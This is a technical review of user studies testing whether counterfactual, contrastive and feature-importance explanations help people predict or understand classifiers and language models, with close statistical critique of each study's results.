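The results partly fit the expectation that feature weights and counterfactuals help with different predictions. People remember the direction of effects and rough trade-offs from weights, and use them to predict new outputs. Exact thresholds are harder to remember, and weights are a poor guide to the smallest edit that changes the output. There is less evidence that a counterfactual gives people a usable threshold near one case, because Wang and Yin's totals don't separate questions near a flipped case from the rest.

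### Significant, not significant, and different

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. Their 286 participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered questions about them, with advice from a virtual agent that was right about 70% of the time. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. The counterfactual explanation gave the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change to produce it, so it was also contrastive. The feature-importance explanation gave each feature of the story a relevance score.

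Participants in the study by Silva and colleagues could not have learned a decision boundary, because there was no trained classifier and the instructions said that a different agent was answering each time. The researchers measured accuracy on the questions, which did not differ significantly between groups. The groups did differ on a 30-item survey of how understandable the explanations seemed, scored from 30 to 210. The counterfactual group averaged 177, the feature-importance group 167 and the group without explanations 158. Counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation (p = .012), but the researchers do not report a significant advantage over no explanation for feature importance.

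As with LIME and the edit path on income records, both results compare an explanation with no explanation, so by themselves they don't show that people found counterfactuals clearer than feature importance. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for these two differences and for the difference between the two explanations, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, assuming 36 people per group.

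| Comparison | Difference in average rating | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual minus no explanation | 19 | 5 to 33 |
| Feature importance minus no explanation | 9 | −6 to 24 |
| Counterfactual minus feature importance | 10 | −3 to 23 |

The first two intervals overlap for most of their length, although only the first excludes zero. The third interval is the one that tests the claim, and it includes zero. The researchers' effect sizes, which adjust for how each person rated the agent before seeing any explanations, support the same conclusion. Counterfactuals beat probability scores by 0.92 standard deviations, and feature importance beat probability scores by 0.61. The difference of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.24, so it could easily be due to chance.

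The mistake is easy to make because almost identical data can produce p-values just below and just above .05, which get different labels. A non-significant result is also compatible with a sizeable effect when groups are small, so people often read "no significant gain" as "no gain" when the experiment was inconclusive.

The same caution applies to the other experiments. Papantonis and Belle's SHAP group significantly outperformed the predictions-only group and their confidence groups did not, but isolating the effect of the scores requires comparing the SHAP group with the third group, which saw everything the SHAP group saw except the scores. In Wang and Yin's experiment, finding that only counterfactuals increased felt understanding on forest cover does not show that they beat feature scores there. Finding a gain on reoffending but not on forest cover also does not show that the effect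 depends on the task. Showing that requires testing the difference between the two gains, because the forest-cover groups were smaller and an equal gain was less likely to reach significance.

Experiments should compare counterfactuals and feature importance directly, with enough people. An experiment needs about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.31 standard deviations. Silva and colleagues had 36, while Wang and Yin's reoffending task had about 160.

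## "Why this word rather than that one": language models

Most of the classifiers described so far chose between two classes. A language model continuing a text is also a classifier, but it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine which one comes next. Every token it did not choose is a possible foil.

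With two classes, naming the foil adds nothing to feature importance. Whatever pushed the lender towards rejection pushed it away from approval by the same amount, so SHAP scores already show why it rejected the application rather than approving it. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and the scores for the chosen token mix together the reasons for preferring it to each of the others. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which continues the text "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard importance methods usually give the most credit to the token just before the gap, here "from". That is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

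### Scoring the gap between two words

Yin and Neubig instead score each input token by its effect on the gap between the fact's score and the foil's. One of their methods is erasure, which blanks out a token and records how far the output score falls. If q(y | x) is the model's score for continuing the text x with y, the contrastive erasure score of token i is

S(i) = [q(fact | x) − q(fact | x without i)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i)].

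The first bracket is the ordinary erasure score for the fact, and the second is the same score for the foil. The table shows the calculation for the dog sentence, using invented numbers.

| Token blanked out | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Fall for "walking" | "Barking" rather than "crying" | "Barking" rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
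| stop | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 4 |

"From" has the highest ordinary score for "barking". It supports "barking", "crying" and "walking" equally, so subtracting the foil's scores removes it. This leaves "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking", the same words that Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores pick out for GPT-2.

Erasure has to run the model again for every token it blanks out. Gradient × input avoids this:

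S(i) = ∇ᵢ[q(fact | x) − q(foil | x)] · xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the model, and the gradient ∇ᵢ gives the rate at which the gap changes with each of those numbers. The dot means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. As with erasure, the result is the fact's ordinary score minus the foil's.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues had already built a contrast into explanations of text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021). The last step of such a classifier multiplies its internal representation of the text, h, by a list of weights for each class, so the gap between the scores of two classes, the fact and the foil, is (w_fact − w_foil) · h. They keep only the part of h that lies along w_fact − w_foil, since the rest doesn't affect the gap. They then remove a feature and measure how much the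 fact's probability falls, computing probabilities over only the fact and the foil.

They applied this to a classifier that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such classifiers tend to answer "entailment" when the sentences share many words. Removing the information about shared words lowered the probability of entailment by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral", but by only 0.006 when it was "contradiction". Someone who knew this could predict that using fewer shared words might change "entailment" to "neutral" but probably not to "contradiction". An ordinary importance score would show only that shared words matter.

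A reader can't study a separate explanation for every foil, but many foils may share one. Yin and Neubig computed contrastive explanations of GPT-2's predictions for frequent words, using 10,000 foils and 500 sentences per word, and grouped the foils whose explanations were alike. When the fact was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". When it was the singular noun "page", one group consisted of plural nouns such as "tabs" and "doors". A reader who learned what separates "he" from the whole group containing "she" would roughly know part of the model's decision boundary.

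Yin and Neubig also tested whether the scores identify the right evidence, using sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammatical form. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". On average, contrastive scores ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the predicted one. But when the deciding word was a determiner directly before the predicted word, ordinary gradient × input for GPT-2 ranked it first nearly every time, while the contrastive version often ranked one or two other words above it.

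### Ten students and GPT-2

To test whether the contrast helps people, Yin and Neubig recruited ten graduate students in machine learning. Each worked through ten pairs of easily confused words, such as "herself" and "himself" or "snow" and "winter", with 40 sentences per pair. The students read the text before the missing word and chose which of the two words GPT-2 had preferred. For each pair, they saw either no explanation or one of four kinds. This produced 4,000 judgements, 800 per condition.

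GPT-2 preferred the correct word in exactly half of the items, so a student who always chose the word that belonged in the sentence would score 50%.

| Explanation | Accuracy, all items | Items GPT-2 got right | Items GPT-2 got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% |
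| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% |

The contrast added 1.6 points to gradient × input and 1.5 points to erasure. If the answers were independent of one another, chance could shift the difference between two conditions by nearly 5 points either way. Yin and Neubig call the gains significant because a statistical model that allows for differences between students and word pairs gave p = .050, exactly their threshold.

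That model's separate results for right and wrong items are hard to reconcile with the table. On the items GPT-2 got wrong, the estimated effect is −1.0 point (p = .460), although raw accuracy was 2.5 and 5 points higher with the contrast. On the items GPT-2 got right, the estimated effect is +2.6 points (p = .005), although the raw changes were +0.75 and −2. Adjusting for who answered which pairs can change such estimates, but a result that depends this much on the adjustment is weak evidence, particularly with ten participants.

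On the examples GPT-2 got wrong, students predicted its choice with 47% to 52% accuracy. This is close to the rate expected from guessing, but it may reflect more than that, because a student who simply chose the better word would have been wrong nearly every time. The students either anticipated some of the mistakes or were unsure which word belonged. Their accuracy was 48.25% without explanations, and no explanation changed it by more than 4 points, which is within the range of chance for 400 answers per condition.

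The students also saw the explanation while predicting the output it explained. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test because an explanation can reveal the answer. Yin and Neubig reply that importance scores do not easily reveal it, and that they wanted to know whether an explanation is enough to work out the model's choice in a single case.

Contrastive scores are more likely than ordinary ones to reveal the model's answer. They take the model's choice as the fact and the other option as the foil, so every score would have the opposite sign if the model had preferred the other word. Suppose a student has to predict whether GPT-2 chose "barking" or "crying" and sees that "dog" counted in favour of its choice. She can infer "barking" from what she knows about dogs, without learning anything about GPT-2. In the same way, an explanation showing that a high debt counted towards the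 lender's decision would reveal that the decision was a rejection. Ordinary scores give the same kind of hint, but words like "from", which fit both options, can obscure it.

The hints cannot have been very strong, since no group reached 66%. But the study measures how well people can decode an explanation of one case, not what they can predict afterwards. A test of learning would need new sentences with the same word pair and no explanations.

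GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated Yin and Neubig's comparison with a current model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes how researchers have since adapted importance scores to newer language models and to answers longer than one token. Its user study asked people to check a model's fact-checking verdicts, not to predict them.

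### Edits that people could not predict

Another approach is to change the words and show what the model does with the new text. Hase and Bansal's automatic word replacements often produced unnatural sentences. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this by training GPT-2 to write the edits, using about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences labelled with the kind of change, such as adding a negation, deleting a phrase or swapping one word. Crowd workers thought that a native speaker had probably written 78% of the model's edits to sentences from a sentiment dataset.

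The main example is "It is great for kids", which a classifier labels positive. Feature importance scores identify "great" and "kids" as the words that matter, but the classifier also labels "It is scary for kids" and "It is great for no one" positive. These edits are not counterfactual explanations in the sense used here, because the label doesn't flip, but they show that the classifier's boundary is not where the importance scores would lead a reader to expect.

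Wu and colleagues tested selected edits with people. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) reports that the participants could not predict the model's behaviour on these edits, and that Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that their method exposes possible weaknesses in the model. Low simulation accuracy therefore counted as a success. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because people learn nothing from an edit whose result they can already guess. But the study corresponds to the first round of a before-and-after test. It shows that people had something to learn from the edits, and a second round would have to test whether they learned it well enough to predict the model's behaviour on new ones.

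Newer language models are better at finding edits that flip a label, especially when they can test those edits on the classifier. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model drafts an edit, the classifier labels it, and the model revises the draft using feedback until the label flips or the attempts run out. On film reviews, this method flipped the label in 96% to 100% of cases, compared with 59% to 92% for three other methods. On a task with pairs of sentences, like Jacovi and colleagues', it succeeded in 44% to 83% of cases. In the user study, three people rated the edits to ten news articles for completeness, feasibility and overall satisfaction, but did not predict the classifier's output.

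### Asking a model what would change its answer

Instead of searching for a counterfactual, somebody using a language model to make a decision could ask the model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the replies are true, using seven models and three small prediction tasks. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from only their age and education. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education make only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask a model about every one and map its whole decision boundary. The other tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

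The researchers then asked each model to change every input so that its own answer would flip, and gave the changed input to the same model in a fresh conversation. They used two versions of the request, one for any change that would flip the answer and one for the smallest such change. They measured overshoot as the distance beyond the nearest true flip, on a scale where 1 is the full width of the dataset.

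| Result | Any flip would do | Smallest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that really flipped the answer (income task, average of seven models) | 97% | 36% |
| Average overshoot of successful edits by OpenAI's o3 (income, house prices, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Edits that matched the nearest flip exactly (all tasks and models) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models could make any change that flipped the prediction, they mostly made enormous ones. In 46% of cases where o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the models had to make the smallest change that would flip the prediction, their changes were usually too small to flip it.

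The lender example shows how each kind of reply affects someone trying to predict the lender's decisions. If the rejected applicant is told that she would have got the loan with an income of 200 and no debt, she learns something true but almost useless, because nearly every case she might wonder about falls between her own and that one. If she is told that an income of 48 would have been enough, she will wrongly predict approval for anyone with an income between 48 and 59 and a debt of 20. The second reply looks much more like a good counterfactual explanation, but it does more harm to her predictions.

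Mayne and colleagues found that an unstable boundary cannot explain most of the failures. When they reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of its failed edits still failed under every wording. Trouble measuring distance does not explain the failures either, since o3 always identified the closest of four candidates in a separate test. A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while working on house prices, it calculated distances correctly but wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers at each step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

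All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. Anyone who can run the model again on the edited input can check whether the answer flips, without relying on the model's self-knowledge. This check catches false claims that a small change would flip the answer, but it does not show whether a smaller change would have worked.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

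Language models more often explain their answers in ordinary prose, without giving an example where the answer changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people can use such explanations to infer the model's answers to related questions. In an example from the paper, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 said it was not.

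For each explanation, language models wrote ten related yes-or-no questions. Crowd workers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each, and the researchers kept only the questions for which it did. The implied answer matched the model's actual answer about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. The match rate was similar whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards. How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how often its implied answers matched the model's, with a correlation of about 0.02.

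These percentages don't measure improvement, because no group inferred answers without an explanation. They also leave out questions that people couldn't answer from the explanation. People predicting what a model will do would face those questions too, and would have to guess.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, compares people's predictions with and without an explanation. The 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered one. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it, and could not choose "cannot tell". This is a counterfactual simulation test, but the explanations were GPT-4's own prose, and the volunteers were not shown examples of altered questions that changed its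 answer.

| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "most" or "some" exchanged | 82% | 84% |
| A condition reversed with an "if" clause | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
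| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy rose by 2 points overall, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, but chance could produce a difference of 5 points either way. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy varied far more with the kind of alteration than with the explanation, ranging from 36% to 82% before anyone had seen an explanation. The average from a test like this therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers included.

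Hong and Roth also put language models in the place of the participants and found far larger gains, of about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. Most of the gain came from the models guessing more often, because the researchers counted a refusal to guess as a wrong answer. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and the questions GPT-3.5 had written, for example, GPT-3.5 went from guessing 44% of the time to 77%, while its accuracy on the questions it did guess rose only from 81% to 85%. The human participants always had to answer, so their scores could not rise in this way.

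The participants' written reasons show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One participant read that some programmes give free or reduced-price lunches to eligible pupils, and concluded that GPT-4 would not think all pupils are guaranteed lunch. In other cases a plausible detail misled participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

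People found reversed conditions the hardest to predict, and were right only 40% of the time even with an explanation. One participant said they could not tell what GPT-4 would answer because the explanation assumed all the conditions would hold, while the new question changed one of them. An accurate flipped case would give the missing information, since it names a change in conditions that reverses the answer.

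## Counterfactual images

When a counterfactual alters a loan application or a sentence, the reader can see which figure or word changed. In a photograph, the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision is usually invisible, so methods for images have to make larger changes. Some copy part of another photograph into the original, and others generate a new image.

### Swapping parts of two photographs

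In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) developed a method that copies regions of one photograph into another. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "crested auklet" and somebody asks why it did not choose "red-faced cormorant". The method takes a second photograph, which the classifier does label "red-faced cormorant", and looks for regions that would change the first photograph's label if they were copied over regions of the first. In this example, it picks out the two birds' beaks.

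The swap happens inside the network. Its early layers, f, turn a photograph into a grid of cells, each a list of numbers describing one region. The later layers turn the grid into a score for each class. The edited grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′).

Here a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. P rearranges the cells of the second photograph, so that a beak can replace a beak even if the birds face different ways. The symbol ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in a. The best explanation produces the new label with the fewest 1s. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Goyal and colleagues make one swap at a time, always choosing the one that raises the new class's score most, until the label changes. Their bird classifier has a 7 × 7 grid, so the first step compares 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps.

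Flipping the label took an average of 7.4 swaps when the other species was chosen at random, and 5.3 when it was a similar one. The example pictures of birds show only the first swap, so a viewer sees the most influential difference but usually not enough changes to flip the label.

The chosen region depends on the foil, as it should in a contrastive explanation. When Goyal and colleagues used a different photograph of the same foil species, the method picked the same region of the original 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they changed the species. However, the original region and its replacement showed the same body part only 20% of the time. One swap replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs, which would puzzle most viewers. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) presents a later version that swaps only matching parts.

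Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, avoid the search altogether. They score each region of a photograph of class A by multiplying three quantities:

a(A) × [max a(B) − a(B)] × a(confidence).

A faster method scores each region of a photograph by multiplying three terms. The first is the region's contribution to the score for the predicted class A. The second is the highest contribution any region makes to the score for the foil B, minus this region's contribution to it. The third is the region's contribution to the classifier's confidence. Suppose a cardinal's red wing scores 0.9 for "cardinal" and 0.8 for "summer tanager", another red bird, while its black face scores 0.6 and 0.1. If 0.8 is the highest tanager score in the photograph, the first two terms give 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the wing and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the face. Repeating the calculation on a photograph of a tanager, with the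 classes reversed, gives the region to compare with the face. This is 50 to more than 1,000 times faster than swapping regions between photographs, but it does not test whether the highlighted difference would flip the label, so the explanation is more contrastive than counterfactual.

### Generating a new image

Some differences between classes have no clear boundaries in an image. Pneumonia, for example, shows up on a chest X-ray as cloudiness in the lungs. A classifier has to use the lungs whether the patient is ill or healthy, so a heatmap marks them in both cases. A counterfactual X-ray can also show how the lungs would have to look for the label to change.

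Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, produce such X-rays with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator makes images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. They train two generators, G to turn healthy X-rays into pneumonia X-rays and F to do the reverse, by minimising

L = L_GAN(G) + L_GAN(F) + 10 L_cycle + L_identity + L_counter.

The two GAN terms penalise unrealistic images. The cycle term penalises any difference between an original X-ray and the result of converting it to the other class and back, which discourages needless changes. The identity term penalises changes to an X-ray that already belongs to the target class. Only the last term involves the classifier being explained, and it penalises a converted X-ray unless that classifier gives it the opposite label with complete confidence.

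The generators flipped the classifier's label on 95% of test X-rays with that last term, but on only 38% without it. Without it, they had still learned to turn one class of real X-ray into the other, so the differences between two classes of images are not always the ones a classifier responds to. The full method still has the realism terms, so it may change features the classifier ignores as well as those it uses. Suppose hospitals usually X-rayed pneumonia patients lying down and healthy people standing up. The generator might then change the posture as well as the cloudiness, even if the classifier used only the cloudiness, and a viewer could not tell which change had flipped the label.

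Requiring complete confidence also pushes the image far beyond the decision boundary. Mertes and colleagues chose this to make the changes obvious to people without medical training, and suggest a target confidence just above 50% for images closer to the boundary. The exaggerated images show viewers the direction in which cloudiness shifts the classifier's decision, but not how much cloudiness is needed to change it.

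Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, used an invertible network, which needs no separate generator. It converts an image x into a list of numbers z = φ(x), and it can run backwards to recover the image exactly. The score is linear in those numbers, f(x) = w · z + b. To change the score, they move z along the weights and run the network backwards:

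x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

The score rises by exactly α(w · w), so the method can place an image on the boundary or at any chosen distance from it. For example, if w · w is 4, an image with a score of −2 reaches a threshold of 0 at α = 0.5. Several values of α give a row of images, like the edit paths described earlier.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are a newer alternative to GANs. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) compares its own method with GANterfactual, a diffusion method called MoPaDi, and a simple baseline that copies the relevant part of the closest positive training image into the original, much as Goyal and colleagues copy a beak. More realistic images can still include extra changes, because a generator trained on all the data can learn every difference between the classes, including those the classifier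 ignores.

### Learning the birds or learning the classifier

People can learn what the real classes look like from these images, and they can also learn what the classifier will do. The bird classifier that Goyal and colleagues trained labelled 79.4% of test photographs correctly, so someone who knew every species and always gave the true species as their prediction would be wrong about the classifier's label on the other 20.6%. Someone who noticed that a classifier relied on the background could predict its labels well and still be very bad at identifying birds.

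Both bird experiments tested whether people had learned to identify the real species. In the first, 26 graduate students in machine learning worked through short sessions, each with a new pair of species, nine training photographs and five test photographs. During training they could see an example of each species, and when they chose the wrong one they received one of three kinds of feedback. In the second experiment, by Wang and Vasconcelos, students studied ten pairs of photographs of two warblers and then classified 20 new ones. The researchers darkened everything outside the highlighted regions.

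| Experiment | What people saw during training | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Only that the answer was wrong | 71.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues | A heatmap for the predicted species | 74.3% |
| Goyal and colleagues | Counterfactual regions in two photographs | 78.8% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | Random regions lit | 60% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | Whole photographs lit | 77% |
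| Wang and Vasconcelos | Counterfactual regions lit | 95% |

The differences in the first experiment are statistically weak. The advantage of counterfactuals was significant at only the 87% level against plain feedback and 51% against the heatmap, so a gap of at least 4.5 points over the heatmap would appear about half the time by chance alone. Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning improved from 61.7% to 72.4% with counterfactuals, a result in the same direction. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that the design needed more than 100 participants.

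The 18-point gain in the second experiment is more impressive because the comparison group saw the same photographs in full. That group had all the information in the highlighted regions, so the benefit must have come from directing people's attention. However, Wang and Vasconcelos do not report the number of students or any measure of uncertainty, and the result covers only one pair of species. If the darkened photographs showed only a throat and a crown, and those happened to distinguish the two warblers, even a poor learner would have done well.

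Neither experiment asked anyone to predict the classifier. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Akula, Wang and Zhu that did, and that included the region swaps of Goyal and colleagues. People who saw counterfactual explanations predicted the model's outputs 30 to 40% better than people who saw none. But the researchers split 60 non-experts among ten conditions and 20 experts among another ten, so each condition had six non-experts or two experts, and each person answered only five test questions. One or two unusually careful participants could produce a gap that large.

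### Predicting with the answer in view

Mertes and colleagues tested their X-rays on 118 people, few of whom had experience in healthcare. Each participant predicted the classifier's label for 12 X-rays and learned the correct answer after each. The researchers chose six X-rays that the classifier had labelled correctly and six it had labelled incorrectly, so a doctor who gave the true diagnosis every time would have scored 50%. Participants could move a slider to change the original into the counterfactual, or to add a heatmap from LIME or from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network to the pixels.

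The counterfactual group was more accurate than the LRP group by 1.47 standard deviations and than the LIME group by 1.55. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person shown counterfactuals did better than about 93% of those shown heatmaps. This is by far the largest advantage over feature importance in any experiment described so far, and the task was to predict what a trained classifier would do.

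The advantage comes partly from the design of the test, though. Participants saw the counterfactual of the X-ray whose label they had to predict, and it always targeted the opposite label. If the slider makes the lungs cloudier, the counterfactual is a pneumonia X-ray, so the classifier must have labelled the original healthy. Anyone who knows that pneumonia looks cloudy can work this out without learning anything about the classifier, as with the contrastive scores for GPT-2. The heatmaps didn't reveal the label in this way, since the researchers had removed the negative scores to avoid confusing people. The study also had no group without explanations and no group with example X-rays, so the heatmaps may have been worse than no explanation.

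Participants also described in their own words what the classifier paid attention to. The counterfactual group mentioned cloudiness more often than the LRP group (by 0.85 standard deviations) and the LIME group (by 0.66), while people with heatmaps often mentioned the spine, the heart or the abdomen. This is better evidence of learning, because people had to state something general. But the graders counted cloudiness as correct because the training data defined pneumonia by it, so a participant who had learned about pneumonia but not about the classifier would have received full marks.

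In a later experiment that included a group without explanations, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024, *Relevant Irrelevance*) tested "alterfactual" images. These are made by changing an image as much as possible while keeping its label and its distance from the decision boundary the same. They are meant to show what the classifier ignores, which a counterfactual leaves unclear, as the lender example showed.

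The definition of an alterfactual does not guarantee that only irrelevant features change. An applicant with an income of 75 and a debt of 40 scores 30, the same as our rejected applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 20. An alterfactual could therefore raise both income and debt, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the lender ignored them. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance to the decision boundary does not prove that only irrelevant features changed, but they found it a good indicator in practice.

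The classifier distinguished ankle boots from sneakers with 96.7% accuracy. The 131 participants predicted its labels for eight pictures, four of which it had misclassified. They could see the explanation while making each prediction and were shown the correct answer afterward. The table gives the differences in participants' accuracy between groups of 32 or 33 people.

| Comparison | Difference (standard deviations) | p |
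|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual and no explanation | 0.28 | .258 |
| Alterfactual and no explanation | 0.79 | .002 |
| Both kinds and no explanation | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Alterfactual and counterfactual | 0.51 | .042 |
| Both kinds and counterfactual | 0.69 | .006 |
| Both kinds and alterfactual | 0.18 | .478 |

Chance could shift each difference by about half a standard deviation either way, so counterfactuals alone may have helped somewhat or not at all. Under a strict correction for six comparisons, which requires a p-value below .0083, the gains over no explanation would remain statistically significant, but the advantage of alterfactuals over counterfactuals would not.

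Alterfactuals may have done well because they also revealed the classifier's answer. Their generator learned to make images that resemble the class the classifier had assigned. If the classifier mistook a sneaker for an ankle boot, the altered picture would tend to look like an ankle boot, and a participant could name the shoe she saw. With a counterfactual, she would have to name the shoe and then choose the other class, and the image was changed much less than in an alterfactual.

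After the predictions, participants rated how far four features, such as the presence of a boot shaft and the colour of the shoe, influenced the classifier. They could still see all the pictures, labels and explanations. The groups did not differ significantly (p = .455), and people without explanations already did well. The alterfactual groups therefore predicted individual labels better without knowing more about which features mattered. An earlier experiment, *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), used an invented system with numerical features. In that experiment, alterfactuals instead improved people's knowledge of which features mattered but made no substantial difference to their predictions.

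### A page of sorted examples

People can also study a classifier by looking at many images alongside its outputs, and Sixt and colleagues used this as their baseline. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. The position of the legs usually determines the type, and colour gives a further clue when the legs are ambiguous. The shape of the blocks is also linked to the type, but background colour and posture are not.

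Every participant judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Of 240 participants, the researchers kept the 192 whose written answers showed they had understood the task. One group saw counterfactual images from the invertible network, with each row showing an animal as its score changed. Another saw 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. A third group saw explanations that highlighted automatically discovered concepts and scored 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

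| Attribute | Counterfactual images (62 people) | Sorted examples (71 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = .441) and could plausibly be anything from 2 points in favour of the sorted examples to 10 in favour of the counterfactuals. Counterfactuals made the colour clue much easier to find, perhaps because each row changed a single animal, whereas the sorted examples included many blue Stretchies and pink Peekies that appeared to refute it. But counterfactuals also led more people to think that the background mattered, which offset some of the gain. The background did change slightly along each row, by 0.045 on a scale where the legs changed by 0.66,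 and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this took it as evidence that the classifier used the background.

Those 12 people were partly right. When Sixt and colleagues changed only the background, the classifier's label flipped 2.6% of the time, not much less than the 3.9% when they changed only the shape of the blocks. Changing the shape tended to push the score in a consistent direction, but changing the background did not. It is reasonable to call the background irrelevant when describing what the classifier has learned in general, but not when predicting how it will label one image near the boundary.

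This experiment did not test whether participants could recognise the animals or predict the classifier's output. To predict it, a participant who knows that colour matters still has to learn what amount of colour outweighs which leg position. The experiment is still the most direct evidence on whether counterfactual images help more than well-chosen examples, and the overall gain is too small to be sure of. The shoe experiment is consistent with this. Its control group also saw the classifier's label after each prediction, and counterfactuals did not significantly improve on that.

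Examples can also help people feel that they understand a classifier. Delaney and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 1,150 people drew objects for a classifier to recognise. When it failed to recognise a drawing, participants rated their understanding of the system higher if they saw other people's drawings from the intended class, but not if they saw drawings from other classes, which are a kind of counterfactual. These ratings don't measure whether participants could predict the classifier's output, and the drawings from other classes sometimes came from three different classes, which may have confused people.

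### Edits that people make themselves

If counterfactual images from software are hard to learn from, it may be because they differ from the ones people would make. Delaney and colleagues asked 42 computer science students to correct 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabelled. For example, a participant saw a 5 that the classifier had labelled 3, and drew or erased parts of it "to help the program correctly label the image". Another five students did the same for 30 mislabelled doodles. The researchers compared the students' images with those from four counterfactual programs, including Wachter and colleagues' method.

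People made larger changes than the three programs that search for small ones. Even the half of the students in the digit study who were told to make the smallest possible changes edited more than those programs, though less than the other students. When the classifier had labelled an incomplete helicopter a mushroom, people added rotor blades, whereas the programs altered a few pixels almost invisibly or failed to produce an image. People's digits were also much more typical of the intended class, as measured by the classifier's average confidence in that class with parts of the network randomly switched off. That confidence was 0.94 for people's digits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the programs'.

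The comparison exaggerates how typical people's edits are, because Delaney and colleagues averaged all the drawings of each item into one image before measuring it, which removed individual quirks. The instructions may also have mattered, since somebody trying to help a program recognise a 5 has good reason to draw a clear 5, even if she knows that a smaller change might be enough.

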